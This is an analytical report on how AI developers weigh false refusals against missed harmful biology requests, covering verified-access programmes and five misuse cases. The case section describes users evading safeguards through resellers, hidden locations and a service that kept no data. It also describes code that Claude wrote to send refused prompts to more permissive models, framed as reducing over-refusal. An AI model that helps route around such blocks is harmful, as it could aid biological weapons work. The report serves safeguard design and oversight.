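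Neither gives a number that a developer could put into the cost formula. A trial with a current model and trained biologists would come closer, but such studies are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what participants can attempt. Until better evidence exists, a developer can still work out at what cost of a miss its choice would change. In the example above, it only needs to judge whether a miss costs less than $1,800, more than $20,000 or something in between. If the developer published that judgement, biologists and security experts could challenge the assumption behind the blocks they encounter.

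## How to give verified experts more access

Even a developer that knows exactly how much harm a missed request would cause can't always tell from the text whether a request is harmful. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask about that venom in exactly the same words.

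*Trusted access* means looser filters for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats rules about who can use which capabilities as a standard safeguard against biological misuse and cites precedents in human genomics.

### What knowing the user adds

A request should change a developer's estimate of harm according to how much more often malicious experts send it than legitimate ones:

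odds of harm after reading = odds before × (chance that a malicious expert sends these words ÷ chance that a legitimate expert does)

If both are equally likely to send the same words, the fraction is 1 and reading the request changes nothing.

A check on the user can still change how likely a request is to be malicious. Suppose one in 1,000 advanced virology requests is malicious, and a verification scheme admits the people who send 95% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the malicious ones. About one in 19,000 requests from admitted users is then malicious. If a wrong block costs $20 and a miss costs $100,000, as in the earlier example, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above about one in 5,000. The developer should therefore block the request from an unverified user but answer the same request from a verified one.

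The case against verification is that it may admit more than 5% of malicious users. A malicious scientist with a real post can pass the same checks as their colleagues. If the scheme admits 95% of malicious users, the same share as legitimate ones, the risk stays at one in 1,000. Expertise also makes a miss worse, since a trained virologist can do more with an answer than a novice can. If a miss costs $1 million, blocking is worthwhile when the risk is above one in 50,000, so the developer should block even the verified group with a risk of one in 19,000. A scheme that screens out only amateurs may therefore not be worth having.

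### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic gives biologists more access through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but questions about life sciences research and development are routed to a weaker Opus model. Participants in the programme can ask Mythos 5.1 those questions. Anthropic developed this biology access with the US government, which also helped it enrol the first participants. Life scientists can now apply to use the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

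OpenAI offers experts two routes to more access. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models, while GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, needs a separate application. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that only select enterprise customers could use GPT-Rosalind. Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI had opened it to eligible organisations worldwide by June. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* requires an Enterprise or Business agreement, with a separate academic plan for labs at US universities. Meeting these rules may not be enough, because the release is limited and applicants may have to wait (OpenAI, *Request access*).

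To get more access to OpenAI's mainline models, applicants must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. Their research purpose must also fit the organisation's mission, so a logistics company applying to study toxins should fail. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time during the access period, and treats false or outdated information as a breach of contract.

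OpenAI also asks the organisation to attest that it has controls such as channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who oversees use. These controls guard against malicious insiders more directly than an identity check does. But the organisation is vouching for itself, so the attestation's value depends on whether OpenAI checks it.

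A scheme then loosens only some filters. Members of Anthropic's programme get safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stay in place, so a verified biologist gets no extra help with hacking. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a parallel scheme with three tiers of access, in which security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. Wrongly admitting someone does less damage if most members never need the loosest tier.

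OpenAI's terms allow only the uses described in the approved application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. A filter can enforce this contractual limit only if the developer gives it a description of the approved project. Otherwise, a member approved for vaccine work could ask about something else and receive an answer.

Monitoring requires records, and Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. OpenAI relies partly on its customers, who must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and it can suspend or end access without a refund. At Anthropic, a dedicated team reviews suspicious accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team detects concerning activity, investigates what the user was doing, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, and strengthens the safeguards.

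### Matching BioTIER's tiers to access levels

BioTIER, SecureBio's set of expert-written biology prompts, already sorts them in a way that a developer could use to set access levels.

| BioTIER tier | Prompts | Unverified users | Verified scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology | 144 | Answer | Answer |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse or use a fallback | Answer, if it fits the approved project |
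| Topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |

Because of the middle row, the developer needs two filters, or two settings of one filter, and should score each against its own list. A perfect filter for the public refuses 398 of the 542 prompts. If the developer also used that filter for verified scientists, it would wrongly refuse 149 of the 293 prompts they should be able to use, or 51%. The scientists' filter would let through 149 of the 398 prompts it should refuse for the public.

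Some legitimate work falls in the last row, since public laboratories study the most dangerous pathogens to prepare for outbreaks. A general scheme for professional biologists is poorly suited to these laboratories. A developer could make separate arrangements with a few named teams under government oversight, or decide that an AI model's help is not worth the risk.

### Five research projects that Anthropic investigated

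The best public evidence about malicious or careless experts comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It includes five biology cases, all involving users who got around Anthropic's block on their regions.

| Research | What the users hid | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya virus, including how well it spreads | Their location, and content sent through a service that kept no data | Blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit the research |
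| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Their location and identity | Kept the researcher to two weak models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Their identity, behind a reseller's account | Let Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom peptides and a system for optimising them | Their location | Mostly allowed the work |
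| Computer redesign of toxins | The toxins' identities in progress reports | Mostly allowed the work |

The chikungunya case shows why information about the user can matter as much as the request. The grant application suggested that civilians were doing the research, but the work was planned at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier had already blocked the requests, but that combination led the company to investigate. Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists through resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

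Harmless professional wording also helped hide what was going on. The platform's developer had Claude write code that sent biology prompts to more permissive models from other companies, and presented the job as reducing over-refusal. Later research documents described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, not gains. Neither description is suspicious by itself, since many honest developers and virologists would use the same words.

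Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. Headlines about scientists furthering "biological weapon research" therefore go beyond what Anthropic found. The venom project had an explicit therapeutic goal, and the orthopoxvirus application focused on weakening the virus.

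### What the cases show about expertise

The cases are good evidence that qualifications are a poor sign of whether someone is safe to give access to. The scientists had relevant training, and at least some belonged to credible institutions and had state funding. A scheme that checked only whether applicants were real biologists could have admitted them all.

Even an honest answer about purpose may not be enough. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's real goal. A reviewer who checked one of these researchers would have found a sincere scientist with an apparently legitimate purpose. To have a chance of finding the problem, the reviewer would have had to check the institution, its funders and how its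 results were used.

Hiding one's location is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in these regions and a scientist there has to hide to get help with even ordinary statistics. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Concealing a toxin's identity from readers of a progress report is more suspicious, though researchers also keep details vague to protect unpublished results.

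Anthropic concludes that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biology capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. That argument is sound when legitimate and malicious users would write the same text, but the venom and toxin projects support it less than Anthropic suggests. They got through because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, so they are weak evidence that no classifier could recognise such research.

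The cases also don't show that verification works. The users came through resellers or from unsupported regions, and none of the biology cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The cases are evidence about what happens when a developer doesn't know its users. No one has yet tested whether a verified user would behave better, or whether Anthropic would notice one who didn't.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose the cases because they were notable and novel. The cases can't show how common such research is, and they leave out anything Anthropic failed to detect. Because the details are secret, readers can't judge whether a project was as worrying as Anthropic thought. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic did share its findings with governments and other AI companies, so some outsiders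 could check them. But Anthropic also offers the kind of access programme it recommends, which is a good reason to want an independent account.

### Who gets left out

Verification excludes people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's main scheme is for organisations, so independent researchers can't apply to it as individuals. Students are in a better position because the approved uses include science education supervised by an institution, but they need a university willing to apply and take responsibility for them.

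Scientists in some countries may have no way to get more access. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations and said it was working with the US government to admit international partners. A country-based rule like this can shut out the scientists who live closest to an outbreak. The company may not get to decide who has access. Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that in June 2026 US authorities blocked access to Mythos 5 over national security concerns and then allowed a limited return. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world, but these don't loosen the filters.

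A scheme can also leave rejected applicants worse off. In the earlier example, if everyone applied, about one in 54 requests from rejected applicants would be malicious, up from one in 1,000 before the scheme existed. A developer could respond by tightening the public filter, even though nearly all of these applicants' requests would still be honest.

Sponsorship would help some independent researchers. A university, hospital or community laboratory could vouch for them and accept responsibility for supervision, and the developer could limit access to one project and a few months. Everyone else needs a good fallback model and a way to appeal. None of this helps people excluded by a national rule, and the developer should take their exclusion into account even when it can't change the rule. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards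 cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

### Privacy and hijacked accounts

Biologists may be reluctant to let an AI company store their unpublished ideas or their patients' data for 30 days. Anthropic addresses this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on data in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer's staff do any human review.

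This protects privacy well, but it leaves a dishonest institution to investigate itself. The concern is practical, because the chikungunya platform tried to hide content by using a service that retained no data. A reasonable compromise would leave the data with the customer but notify the developer of every serious alarm, without sharing the text. An independent reviewer bound by confidentiality could then read the flagged exchanges. The customer would give up some privacy, though much less than if the developer stored everything.

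Verified accounts are also worth stealing. In one cybercrime case in the same threat report, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. OpenAI's 24-hour rule might not have shortened that, because the 24 hours start only when the customer suspects something. Sharing is harder to spot than theft because the account's owner cooperates. More than a dozen unrelated customers used the account behind the orthopoxvirus application, exchanging tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

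That volume is a warning sign. A developer can compare each account's activity with its approved project, require every member to log in personally, and ask for fresh proof of identity when the subject or pace of work changes sharply. These checks will sometimes interrupt an honest scientist who has started a new project, so asking for a short confirmation is a better first response than suspending the account.

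### Models outside any scheme

No company's verification scheme covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. BioTIER's results suggest that some of these models answer most of the prompts they should refuse, and the chikungunya platform sent refused requests elsewhere. Critics can fairly ask why honest biologists should fill in forms when others can avoid the check.

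A verification scheme still controls access to any help that the best restricted model can give beyond the best model available without checks. The bird flu case shows that this extra help can matter. Anthropic's classifiers left the researcher with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A stronger open model might have given more, and the advantage of restricted models shrinks as open models improve. Developers should therefore compare their restricted capabilities with open models regularly, and stop requiring verification for any help that a free model gives equally well.

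### How an outsider could judge a scheme

The number of scientists enrolled says little about whether a scheme works. An assessor with the developer's cooperation could look for better signs:

- **False applications fail.** If an assessor submits 60 applications with invented credentials and the developer approves none, the true approval rate for such applications is probably below 5%. The assessor should also arrange for real scientists at cooperating institutions to propose projects that ought to raise concern, because invented credentials test only for impostors.
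- **Honest applicants succeed.** The developer should publish approval rates and waiting times by country, type of institution and career stage. It should also count people who give up halfway, since a long form can exclude as many researchers as a strict rule.
- **The loosened filter draws the right line.** Members should get answers to nearly all dual-use prompts within their projects and to almost none from the most dangerous tier. Those results should hold in both plain and academic wording, as a paired-wording test would show.
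- **The developer notices a hijacked account.** With a member's consent, a test team can take over an account, change how it is used, and measure the hours until someone responds. After a ban, the team can also measure how long it takes to get back in.
- **Reviews lead to decisions.** The developer should report how many accounts it suspended, for what reasons, and how many appeals succeeded. No suspensions could mean that every member behaves well or that nobody is looking, and planted violations would show which.
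- **Someone independent reads the case files.** A government institute or outside expert could examine the evidence in confidence and state whether the published account is fair. For the five biology cases, such a reader could settle whether Anthropic's concern was justified without naming a single scientist.
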